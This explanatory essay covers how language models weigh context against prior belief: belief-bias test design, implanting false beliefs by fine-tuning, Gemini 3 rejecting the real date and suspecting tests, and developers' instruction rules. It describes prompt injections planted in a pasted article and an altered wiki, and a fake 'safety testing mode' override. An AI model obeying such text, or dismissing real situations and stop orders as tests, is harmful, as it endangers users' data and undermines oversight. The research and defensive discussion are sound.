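| What counts as correct | Logic decides | The instruction decides, and it is often unclear |
| How researchers establish prior belief | Common knowledge, or other people's ratings | The model's own answer without the text |
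| What they cross | Validity with believability | Often nothing, since every text contradicts the belief |
| Neutral controls | Abstract arguments or invented words | Invented entities or irrelevant texts, in some studies |
| Instructions | Assume that the premises are true | Use the text, use your own knowledge, or no instruction |
| Response measure | Yes or no, sometimes with confidence or response time | An answer that matches the text, the memory or neither, or the probabilities of the answers |
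| Unit of analysis | The person, who judges several arguments | The question, which a few models answer |
| Main confounds | Odd premises, matching words, doubt about what "follows" means | Guesses that look like beliefs, prompt wording, leftover clues, biased automatic judges |

AI researchers have a large advantage over psychologists because they can ask a model what it believes and then test it in a new conversation, where it has no memory of its answer. A person might remember answering and try to be consistent. The most useful method AI researchers can borrow from psychology is to test both valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

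### The case that conflict tests leave out

In the first 1983 experiment, people's most common error was accepting a believable conclusion that the premises neither proved nor ruled out. The equivalent test for a model uses a question the model already has an answer to and a text that doesn't answer it.

The text in a simple conflict test always states an answer, so the test can't show what a model does when the answer is missing. A model could get every item right by copying whatever name it finds in the text, and still fill gaps from memory. Suppose a user asks what notice period a contract sets, and the contract doesn't mention one. A model makes this error if it replies "30 days" because most such contracts set that period. The error is especially easy to miss when the remembered answer is true.

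Some benchmarks include passages that don't answer the question. FaithEval, which Ming and colleagues released in 2024, has 2,400 such questions, according to *Thomson* (2026). One passage gives figures for driving alone in 2009, but its only carpooling figures are from 2015. The question is which group was larger in 2009, so the model should answer "unknown". *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often gave wrong answers to such questions with undue confidence. But any answer other than "unknown" counts as an error, so the score doesn't separate remembered answers from guesses.

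*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) comes closer by pairing a context that contains the key information with one that lacks it. A model that gives the correct answer without the key information has probably remembered it. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024), models without post-training often did this despite instructions to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer. *LastingBench* (2025) removes the context altogether. A correct answer then shows that the model could have relied on memory, but not that it does so when the context is there.

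Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, wrote unanswerable questions about Wikipedia introductions to famous topics and about copies of them with invented names, dates and numbers. If belief causes models to answer when they should decline, they should decline more often on the invented copies. On the questions that required reasoning, one OLMo model was 4 points more accurate on the invented copies, another was 5.5 points less accurate, and the other seven models changed by less than 3 points. This is little evidence of belief bias, but the test was weak. A model that has read about the Apollo programme may still not know the fact that the document leaves out, in which case it has no prior belief to answer from.

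Other collections omit passages that contain no answer. For each question, *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) supplies an original passage and one with a swapped name, and both contain an answer.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match to the human design. It tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B could judge if one sentence implied another, and separately had each model label the second sentence true, false or unknown. To create unsupported conclusions, the study replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to judge wrongly that a conclusion followed when they had labelled it true, which is the same error people make. The comparison group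 seems to have combined conclusions labelled false with those labelled unknown, so the study can't show whether disbelief has a separate effect.

### Finding out what the model believes

A fully crossed design starts by measuring the model's prior belief. The researcher should do this in a separate conversation, because models resist a text more after they have answered the question.

Many studies establish a model's prior beliefs too loosely. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) uses prompts that tell the model to output only a name, so a guess looks the same as a belief. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) treats whatever the model generates as its knowledge and builds a contradicting statement from it. The statement is then sure to contradict the model's answer, but that answer may still be a guess. Sun and colleagues removed many guesses by requiring consistent answers across rewordings.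 Researchers could improve on this method by allowing "I don't know" and by asking each version several times to see how firm the belief is.

How a question is asked also affects what a model seems to know. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never named a book's author correctly. But when they compared the probabilities of the right answer and a random wrong one, the right answer was more probable at least half the time in every model and category. They take this as a sign that the models favour the right answer. Guessing would also give 50 percent, though, so the lowest scores are very little evidence of this.

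*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes an easy mistake, in which a researcher deletes the supplied facts and then also deletes the instruction to use them because it no longer seems to apply. Any difference in the results could then come from either change. Keeping the strict instruction is also a poor way to measure belief. Models given this instruction without any facts scored 0.035 on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, presumably because they were obeying the instruction and not because they knew almost nothing.

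Even an irrelevant text can stop a model from giving an answer it knows. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which this happened in over 60 percent of cases. Researchers should therefore ask each question both with no text and with an unrelated text of about the same length.

A strict test of belief leaves each model with its own set of questions. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 had the most questions left. A fair comparison between models therefore has to use the questions that all of them passed, or a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question.

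### Writing and crossing the texts

Suppose the model firmly believes that the Prado, an art museum, is in Madrid and rejects the claim that it is in Lisbon. The researcher writes four short texts and asks the model either "Is it established that the Prado is in Madrid?" or the same question about Lisbon.

| | Believed claim: the Prado is in Madrid | Disbelieved claim: the Prado is in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
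| The text supports the claim | "The Prado is a museum in Madrid." | "The Prado is a museum in Lisbon." |
| The text does not support it | "The Prado lent two paintings to a gallery in Madrid." | "The Prado lent two paintings to a gallery in Lisbon." |

If the instruction is to use only the text, the right answers are "yes" in the first row and "no" in the second. The unsupported texts also mention the city, because otherwise a model could answer correctly by checking whether the name appears, much as people respond to matching words in an argument. A second set of texts about the Gulbenkian Museum, which is in Lisbon, makes Lisbon the believed city and Madrid the disbelieved one, so that any general preference for one city's name cancels out.

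People have to check the test texts. McKenna and colleagues found that 9.6 percent of their random sentences actually implied the conclusion, so some of the model answers counted as errors were correct. Tighidet and colleagues had an AI system draft their questions and answers, and human reviewers had to intervene in almost half of them. The reviewers also wrote rules to keep the edited documents coherent, for example that the dead and the injured must still add up to the stated number of casualties.

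Claims about invented things, such as "The Orvane Museum is in Teldra", provide the neutral condition. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) checked that its model answered questions about invented entities no better than chance without the passage, and every test that uses invented entities needs this check. Suppose a model accepts claims about invented museums less often than claims it believes and more often than claims it disbelieves, both when the passage supports the claims and when it doesn't. The two differences then measure how much belief raises acceptance and how much disbelief lowers it.

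Invented items can themselves affect accuracy, however. All nine models in *MemoReason* did worse at reasoning about invented entities when the answer depended on those entities. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent across the whole test. When models got these reasoning questions wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1 to 3 percent of the time, so they were not simply recalling it. Unfamiliar names probably make the reasoning harder. Replacing only some of the names does not solve this, because accuracy tended to be lowest when about half were invented, perhaps because the remaining real names conflicted with the new details.

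Removing the names altogether doesn't make the items neutral either. McKenna and colleagues also tested sentences with placeholders such as "location X", and the models were more likely to say that one sentence implied another when the first used a rarer verb phrase than the second. Word frequency can therefore bias a model even when it has no belief about the subject.

### Varying the instruction and the wording

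The researcher then gives the same texts and questions under three instructions: answer only from the text, answer only from your own knowledge, or no instruction about the source. This extends Handley and colleagues' method of asking people to judge by logic or by belief. When told to use its own knowledge, the model should answer yes to Madrid and no to Lisbon regardless of the text. With no instruction, there is no clearly right answer, and the results show only what the model does by default.

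Without this step, researchers can mistake instruction-following for a general tendency to rely on the text. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, models that received wrong facts scored 0.005 under a strict instruction to use them and 0.231 under a more permissive one. Sun and colleagues also varied how forcefully they worded each instruction, which changed overall accuracy but not which kinds of text were hardest. Patterns across conditions are therefore probably more dependable than any single rate.

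Each question also needs several templates, including some that reverse the order of the answer options. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that most models favoured either "yes" or "no", which their overall accuracy did not show. The crossed design reveals such a preference because the correct answer is "yes" for some items and "no" for others.

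*Represented but misread* (2026) provides the best evidence that signal detection theory suits language models. The researchers tried to change models' readiness to give one answer without changing the evidence. The response criterion (c) moved reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, and discriminability (d′) in only three. Reversing the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so measuring c with a single template reveals little about the model in general.

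*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of wording from the choice of facts. The study paired each of 25 facts with the same five ways of asserting a falsehood, then compared the wordings fact by fact. It also included 20 questions with true premises, all of which the model answered correctly. Without these controls, a model that rejected every premise would have looked very resistant to falsehoods.

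Researchers can extend the design by varying how strongly the text supports the claim. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does something similar for decisions about when a model should act. It plots the share of "yes" answers against a score for the evidence. The steepness of the curve corresponds to d′, and the point where answers change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" corresponds to c. For museums, the texts might mention a loan to a Madrid gallery (weak support), a director who commutes across Madrid (stronger), or a street address in Madrid (strongest).

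Some studies replace the yes-or-no question with a comparison of probabilities. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) first obtained the model's own answer, then checked whether that answer or the text's answer was more probable after the model had read the text. By this measure, Qwen3-8B favoured the text in 88 percent of cases on one set of questions and 98 percent on another. Comparing probabilities avoids having to interpret free answers, but it excludes the response "the text doesn't say", which is correct in half of the crossed design.

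### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A model receives the instruction to use only the text, and the table shows how often it says yes.

| | Believed claims | Disbelieved claims |
|---|---|---|
| Text supports the claim | 98% | 90% |
| Text does not support it | 40% | 3% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.9 | 0.3 |

A simple conflict test covers only claims that the text supports but the model disbelieves. The model would look reliable on this test, with a context-following rate of 90 percent. The test would miss the errors on claims that the model believes but the text doesn't support, which the model labels as supported 40 percent of the time. These errors are more serious for someone using the model to check whether a report backs up its claims.

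Applying the formulas for d′ and c to each column shows that the model is much more lenient towards claims it believes. It also seems worse at telling supported from unsupported claims when it believes them, but this second conclusion is much less certain. With 100 independent questions in each cell, the difference in c is 1.2 with a standard error of about 0.2. The difference in d′ is about 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.4, so it would be only just distinguishable from zero. With 400 questions per cell, both standard errors would halve.

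Suppose the same model said yes to 95 percent of supported claims about invented things and 5 percent of unsupported ones. Disbelief would then have changed its answers only slightly, and belief would account for nearly all of its errors. Telling the model to trust documents more would not help, because it already follows them when they contradict its beliefs. It would need to recognize when a document doesn't address a claim.

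### Does the model believe the claim or only use it?

The crossed design measures what a model answers, but not whether it believes what it read. Slocum and colleagues developed their three tests (indirect use, resistance to challenge and internal representation) to measure belief. They compared three ways of giving a model 24 false claims, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B.

The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was direct editing of selected parameters. The third was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker before each generated document. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

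Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the claims in indirect tasks, while editing mostly failed. When the researchers challenged the models, those that had only read a prompt often gave the claim up, whereas those trained on documents usually kept it. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, they asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

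Document training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model can therefore pass one test of belief and fail another.

Testing whether models keep a claim when challenged somewhat favours those trained on documents over those given the claim in a prompt. All the support for a prompted claim is in the conversation, where an opponent can outweigh it, while the trained model has seen thousands of documents that agree with each other. Similarly, someone who has read one leaflet will change their mind sooner than someone who has read many books, but may still have believed the leaflet. Abandoning a claim under challenge is therefore evidence that a model believed it weakly, but not necessarily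 that it didn't believe it at all.

To study internal representations, the researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A probe trained on general knowledge classed most of the false claims as true after either prompting or document training. The researchers then built a stricter probe for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by including implanted claims in the probe's training. This probe correctly classed most of the implanted falsehoods it had not seen as false. But it missed all the document-trained claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe can succeed without the model disbelieving the claim, because it might be responding to the style of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing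 surprise than ordinary web pages.

A true answer found inside a model is also hard to interpret. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports that Minerva-7B went along with a falsehood 29 times, and that in 25 of those cases the true answer was readable in its internal activity. This is consistent with the model accepting the falsehood without believing it, but a model might also represent an answer it has considered and rejected.

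A useful way to check any test of belief is to tell the model to pretend to believe a false claim. When Slocum and colleagues did this, the model kept up the pretence well on direct and multiple-choice questions, but badly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. If they had asked only direct questions, they could not have told the pretence from belief.

Sutradhar and Roger adapted these tests to claims in a prompt, using indirect questions. One prompt states that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers then ask the model to plan a trip to Canada's capital that allows for its altitude, or to estimate the capital's height above sea level. They count a response as belief only if the model acts on the claim and never names the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning.

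They also trained Qwen3-8B to treat any claim inside a special marker as its own knowledge, using documents about many other claims. On simple questions about new claims, the share of responses that counted as belief rose from 9 percent in the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 claims. The trained model still abandoned claims under pushback more often than models trained on documents about a single claim. Rewarding it for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt raised some of the scores further. The researchers acknowledge that the model may just have learned to stop naming its source, which would make those scores poor evidence of belief. The 86 percent figure also doesn't show how an ordinary model treats an ordinary prompt, because the researchers had trained this one to believe such claims.

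### Human methods that need a substitute

Response times help psychologists work out which judgement people reach first. A model's response time depends mostly on the hardware and the length of its output, so researchers can instead vary how much the model reasons before it answers. Tighidet and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort, and its accuracy was 3.1, 4.4 and 4.4 points lower on invented material than on real material. More reasoning didn't remove the effect of familiarity. Extra reasoning is only roughly equivalent to giving people more time, since a model may use it to defend its first answer.

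Time pressure also matters when researchers recruit people for comparison. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that online workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry, and so to rely on belief. A model that reasons at length may look less biased than these workers partly because they had an incentive to answer quickly.

Saying random digits aloud uses up a person's working memory, which has no obvious equivalent in a model. Researchers could put unrelated text between the passage and the question, or give the model a second task. Since unrelated text can change how closely a model follows a passage for reasons other than memory, the same text has to appear in all four cells of the design. The relevant result is a change in the difference between believed and disbelieved claims, not in overall accuracy.

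A sample of independent participants is the hardest part of a psychology experiment to reproduce with language models. Running one model many times shows how much its answers vary, but the sample is still one model. Treating different models as participants is also risky. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared models' accuracy when logic agreed with intuition and when it didn't. The average gap across 14 models was 10.8 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.028) under a standard test that assumes independent participants. But four of the models were versions of Llama and three were versions of Gemini 2.5. Related models share training data and methods, so 14 models provide less evidence than 14 unrelated people would.

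For claims about one model, questions can take the place of participants if the analysis accounts for which questions are related. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested belief bias with 672 prompts per condition, but these came from only seven templates. If the prompts were evenly divided among the templates, one oddly worded template could distort 96 answers. Tighidet and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling whole documents instead of single questions when they calculated their margins of error. The hierarchical models that Trippas and colleagues used for people could also handle questions and templates.

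Small sets of questions are also a poor basis for ranking models. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reviews attempts to measure how prone individual people are to various biases. Composite scores that used one question per task had reliabilities between 0.23 and 0.48, where 1 means perfectly consistent measurement. A belief-bias test with several questions exceeded 0.70. Results for people don't carry over exactly to models, but a ranking based on a few conflicts probably depends a good deal on which conflicts the researcher chose.

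## When should a model accept what its context says?

In most conversations, people don't tell the model whether to answer from a document or from its own knowledge, so it has to infer this from what they are trying to do. It should follow the context in at least five common situations. In some of these it should believe the context, while in others it only needs to report what a text contains or accept it for the sake of the task.

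### Five cases for deference

The simplest case is a fact newer than the model's training. Suppose a user pastes in this morning's news that a minister has resigned. The model's only reason to doubt the report is its belief that the minister is still in office, which was true when its training ended. If the source is reasonably reliable, the model should believe the report and use it in the rest of the conversation, for example when drafting a letter to the minister's successor.

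A model should usually also accept private information, such as a user's account of a sister's allergy or the sales figures in a company's own spreadsheet. The model learned nothing about these in training, so they seldom conflict with its prior beliefs, and the user nearly always knows better. This applies less to the user's explanations. Someone who reports a rash is probably right about having one, but may be wrong about what caused it.

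A model should accept the premise of a hypothetical or a story. If it is helping a novelist write about a France governed from London, it shouldn't interrupt the scene to point out that the capital is Paris. It also shouldn't carry the premise over when the novelist later asks a factual question about France.

A model can summarise a document without accepting its claims. If a pamphlet blames a disease on radio masts, the summary should include that claim and attribute it to the pamphlet. If the model silently replaces the claim with the real cause, the reader will be misled about what the pamphlet says. The model can add that the claim is false, as long as the reader can tell the comment from the summary.

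The last case is correction by the people responsible for the model. Suppose a developer tells an AI agent to stop a clean-up job because it is deleting the wrong files, but the agent has checked and believes they are the right ones. The agent should still accept the correction and stop, though it need not believe the developer is right and can say that it disagrees. If it stopped only when persuaded, the correction would fail whenever the agent's own mistaken belief was the problem. The developer can have the authority to stop the job without being an expert on everything, so the agent should believe the developer's factual claims only to the extent that they are likely to be true.

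### How far a source should move a belief

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the amount by which a source should change a belief. It depends on how probable the claim seemed beforehand, and on how much more often the source would assert the claim if it were true than if it were false:

P(true | asserted) = P(true) × P(asserted | true) / [P(true) × P(asserted | true) + P(false) × P(asserted | false)]

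Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 1 percent. A careful source would assert it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 0.1 percent of the time if it were false. After the careful source asserts it, the probability is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

A careless source would also assert the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true, but 30 percent of the time if it were false. Then the probability is

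(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

Out of 100,000 claims like this one, 1,000 are true, and each source asserts 900 of those. The careful source also asserts 99 false claims, so about 90% of its assertions are true. The careless source also asserts 29,700 false claims, so only about 3% of its assertions are true.

The same careful source can't make a claim likely if the claim is improbable enough. If the model had given the claim a probability of one in a million, the source would raise that only to about 0.09 percent. A model should therefore revise its beliefs about a golfer's decision much more readily than its beliefs about the law of gravity, even when the texts that contradict them are equally reliable.

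Several careless sources can together be strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Each independent report multiplies the odds by three, so seven of them would raise the probability from 1 percent to about 96 percent, while seven copies of one report would raise it only to 3 percent. By this standard, models are wrong to follow a passage more closely after reading it several times, as some did in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

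When judging a source's reliability, a model should consider how often the source would assert *this particular claim* if it were false, which can be far less often than the source makes errors in general. Suppose a newspaper misprints the winning lottery number 1 percent of the time, and there are ten million possible numbers. Before reading the newspaper, a reader should give any particular number a tiny probability. Afterwards, the reader should be 99 percent confident in the printed number, because a misprint could have produced any of the others instead. So one ordinary source can be enough reason to believe a claim that was very improbable beforehand. This reasoning fails if someone might have chosen the claim to deceive, because the source would then assert that claim often even if it were false.

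These probabilities determine what the model should believe, but what it should answer also depends on the question. Suppose a careless report names a city as a country's capital, and the model is 3 percent confident that the report is right. If a user asks which capital the report gives, that confidence is irrelevant, because the question is about the report and the model can read the name there. If the user asks what the capital is, the confidence matters, and a good answer would give the model's own view and mention that the report names a different city.

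Whether a model should act on what its context says depends on how likely the context is to be true and how much harm a mistake would do. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. An agent pays a user's bills automatically, but if the payee's bank details have changed, it should ask before paying. If the agent is 90 percent sure that the new details are genuine and the bill is £10,000, paying at once has an expected loss of £1,000, while asking takes the user a minute, so the agent can reasonably believe the details and still ask first.

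### Models that reject the present

Google's Gemini 3 shows what can go wrong when a model defers too little to its context. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts an early test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it the year was 2025, it rejected this and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date and apologised once it had access to live information.

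*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes similar behaviour in ordinary work. The writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. In the lightly edited reasoning summary that Google shows users, the model treated the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Its stated reasons included that its own instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, which it took to be in the future, and that it did not recognise GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released. In another conversation, its reasoning included the claim that Gemini 3 did not exist.

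Both reasons are mistakes in probability. Companies release a model months after its training data ends, and people then use it for a year or more, so nearly every true date the model encounters will be later than the events in its training data. Any single date is improbable beforehand, but a system's clock is usually right. The absence of GPT-5 from training data that ended in 2024 is not evidence against a 2025 release, because the data would not mention that release whether or not it happened.

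Access to search results ended the argument with Karpathy, but it has not reliably fixed the problem. In February 2026, users still reported that the model's reasoning treated genuine search results as satire, speculation or part of a test, though it usually reached a sensible answer after a lot of wasted reasoning. All of this evidence comes from individual users, so it doesn't show how often the model behaved this way, and summaries of a model's reasoning may not fully reflect what determined its answer.

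A model is sometimes right to suspect that it is being tested. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, by Andon Labs, describes a case from the company's simulated tests of AI agents. OpenAI's software gives GPT-5 the current date, which ought to prevent Gemini's mistake. But one simulation gave the date as 10 August 2026, and GPT-5-mini noticed that this contradicted its system date of 17 September 2025. It planned to point out the discrepancy and ask whether to simulate the later date. That is a good response to conflicting sources, although it spoils the test.

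One possible cause of Gemini's suspicion, suggested by the title of the post about it, is training on tests. The model could reproduce a *canary string*, a unique code that the makers of the BIG-bench test collection include so that developers can keep the tests out of training data. Google therefore probably trained the model on some test material. Reading many tests might lead a model to expect them, but knowing the code doesn't establish that this happened to Gemini.

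### Why it matters that a model takes its situation to be real

Most of Gemini's errors here wasted time or annoyed people. The same belief could do much more harm in an agent that can delete files, send money or run a company's servers. If the agent thinks the servers aren't real, it has less reason to be careful with them. It may also ignore an engineer who tells it to stop, because it thinks the engineer isn't a real person either.

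A model that always suspects a test might always behave well because it expects somebody to be checking, but it could equally conclude that nothing it does counts, so nobody should rely on this suspicion. The suspicion also makes tests less informative, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a simulation. Andon Labs objected to giving GPT-5 the date for this reason.

Even a well-founded suspicion that it is in a simulation should make little difference to what an agent does. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and it can finish a job slightly faster by skipping a backup. Skipping the backup is harmless in a simulation, but in reality it has a one in ten chance of destroying records worth £1 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × £1 million, or £5,000, to save a few seconds. Skipping the backup would be right only if the agent were almost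 certain that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI (2025) takes roughly this approach in its October 2025 Model Spec, which requires models to act as if their side effects were real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if they are probably in a simulation, in training or in a test. This is acceptance in Stalnaker's sense, since a model can believe that it is in a test, and even say so, as long as it acts on the assumption that the effects are real. The rule seems wiser than trying to train models never to suspect a test, because their suspicions will often be right.

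OpenAI kept the rule in its revision of 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new wording and reports that the rule has the highest level of authority, so no user or developer can remove it, although they can tell the model explicitly that the effects aren't real. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, because an action's intended effects are just as real. Under a new section, models should also support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and flag any disagreement with the decisions people make. OpenAI moved its more general principle about limiting side effects to a lower level that users can override, which Mowshowitz regrets.

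It is less clear how well models follow these rules. OpenAI has tested its models against the Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. The tests covered text conversations but not agents, for which the rule about side effects matters most.

### When the false belief is the user's

A model can also fail to accept what users say about their own beliefs, the subject they know best. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Belief in the Machine* with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. They collected 500 true sentences in ten subjects from reference works such as Britannica, then wrote a false version of each by altering it slightly. For example, they changed the country where QR codes were invented in 1994 from Japan to the UK. From these 1,000 sentences they built 13 tasks and gave them to 15 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and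 Llama 3.

In one task, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, so the answer is always yes. GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine whether a user believed that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, although the user had just said so. The models confirmed that the user held the belief 92.1 percent of the time when it was true, but only 54.4 percent when it was false. When the false belief was somebody else's, they confirmed it 80.7 percent of the time. Perhaps developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and the habit doesn't extend to people outside the conversation.

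The same failure occurred with beliefs that were true but new. A user told GPT-4o that they believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, then asked whether they believed it. The model said no and claimed that the two men had not won the prize, but they had won it shortly before the study appeared. GPT-4o was out of date about the prize, and it also answered whether the claim was true when the user had asked only what they themselves believed.

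Wording mattered in other tasks too. When the models judged whether a statement was true, they were right 92.1 percent of the time if the prompt contained a phrase such as "I know", and 85.7 percent of the time if it didn't. Suzgun and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely too much on surface cues. That is partly fair, but people do tend to say "I know" when they have better grounds, so it is reasonable to give the phrase a little weight.

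Much of the failure with false beliefs may come from how models interpret the question. The models that Nguyen and Salim tested did much better when told not to check facts, which would be surprising if they couldn't tell a person's belief from a fact. "Do I believe that?" is a strange question to ask someone else, and a user who typed it might well want to know whether the belief was correct.

Such errors still matter when a person's belief is important information, whether or not it is true. A patient who says "I believe I have cancer" may be wrong, but a doctor needs to know that they believe it, so an assistant taking the doctor's notes should record it. An assistant talking directly to the patient can acknowledge the fear without agreeing with the belief, and then explain what the symptoms do and don't suggest.

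### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, in what it calls the chain of command. In the October 2025 version, the highest rules come from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and finally defaults that users can change by the way they write. Search results, other tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have "No Authority", so the model should ignore any instructions they contain unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

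OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article with five productivity tips and asks for an email summarising them. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary, ignore the instruction, and ask the user whether it belongs there. In another example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, which gives the page some authority. But an attacker has altered the page so that it instructs staff to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should stop and check, because a real IT department is unlikely to ask for this.

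This ranking applies to instructions, and a text with no authority to give them can still be good evidence. In the productivity example, the model takes the tips from the article but ignores the command in it. Even if Gemini 3 had followed such a ranking perfectly, it could still have rejected the date in its search results, because the chain of command doesn't cover how reliable search results are.

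OpenAI has since clarified its guidance on how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to a note of 18 August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The October 2026 revision then added a section on using context carefully, which covers earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen explains that before using available information, a model should consider whether it might be out of date, open to misreading or wrong for the audience. For example, if a user once mentioned her pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

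According to the section, then, context can be true and still be the wrong thing to use. However, its examples may not help much with difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so a model can't learn from them what to do when considerations conflict. The changed bank details are arguably one of these easy examples, since almost any cautious person would check them.

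Anthropic relies less on ranking in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), most of which describes considerations to weigh. The document says that Claude should usually understand its situation well enough to construct for itself "any rules we might come up with". It does name Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and users as the parties whose instructions count. Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not commands. It should also judge each source by its quality, trusting an established programming tool more than a dubious website. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic adds that it may issue further guidelines on matters such as tool integrations, because such guidelines can supply knowledge that Claude lacks by default.

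OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules lead to much the same behaviour on documents, since neither company wants a model to treat instructions in a web page as orders. They differ more in how they expect a model to handle situations the rules don't mention. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* moves somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach by asking models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz still thinks the gap between the two companies' documents may have widened, because OpenAI's values are still principles of action while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character.

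A ranking of speakers lets people predict what a model will do and check whether it did. But a model has to use judgement to decide what to believe. It couldn't determine from a ranking whether a particular news story about GPT-5 was genuine, and a rule to believe all users or all search results would be worse than no rule.

### The case against deferring too readily

The arguments so far favour a model that accepts what its context says. The main objection is that people who want a model to do harm can supply any premise that makes the harm look acceptable. An operator could falsely say that a dangerous product had passed its safety checks, or that a conversation was only a drill. A model's other safeguards become less effective as it accepts its operator's premises more readily.

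The objection is right about claims that honest and dishonest people would both make. Suppose 1 percent of the people who ask how to open a certain lock are burglars. If 90 percent of the honest people and 60 percent of the burglars say they are locksmiths, the claim lowers the probability that the speaker is a burglar only from 1 to about 0.7 percent. It is nearly worthless as evidence, so the decision depends on what was reasonable without it. Explaining how to open a common lock is probably fine, because most people who ask are honest and the information is easy to find. But a 0.7 percent chance of a dishonest speaker would be far too high if the request could help someone kill thousands of people.

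Both companies limit how far an operator's premise can change the model's behavior. In one of OpenAI's examples from October 2025, a system message says the model is in a "safety testing mode" with all safety policies off. The model should still refuse to produce sexual content about minors, because no message can suspend its highest rules. Anthropic keeps some protections for users that operators can't remove. Claude should always refer users to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, and it should never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely wants to know.

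A model that doubted every premise would be safer only in a narrow sense. If a hospital told a model that its users were nurses and the model didn't believe it, the model could withhold dosing information that a nurse needs. Limits on what a model accepts work better when they depend on how severe and permanent the harm would be if the premise were false, rather than on how surprising the premise is. The news that Gemini 3 rejected was surprising, but believing it would have been harmless even if it had been false.

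A model should also accept a premise more readily when it is a reason to hold back than when it is permission to act. Obeying a fake message to stop a job usually causes only a delay, since someone can restart the job, but acting on a fake payment authorisation may lose the money for good. An agent should therefore generally need less evidence to stop than to go ahead. There are exceptions. For an agent that monitors patients overnight, a fake order to stop could be as dangerous as a fake permission, so the agent should alert a person before it stops monitoring.

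## When does following the context become a weakness?

A model with a high context-following rate may be using its context well, or it may be failing in one of four ways. It may accept a false claim in a retrieved document, follow an instruction hidden in a document, defer to a user's mistaken opinion, or drift from its earlier views over a long conversation.

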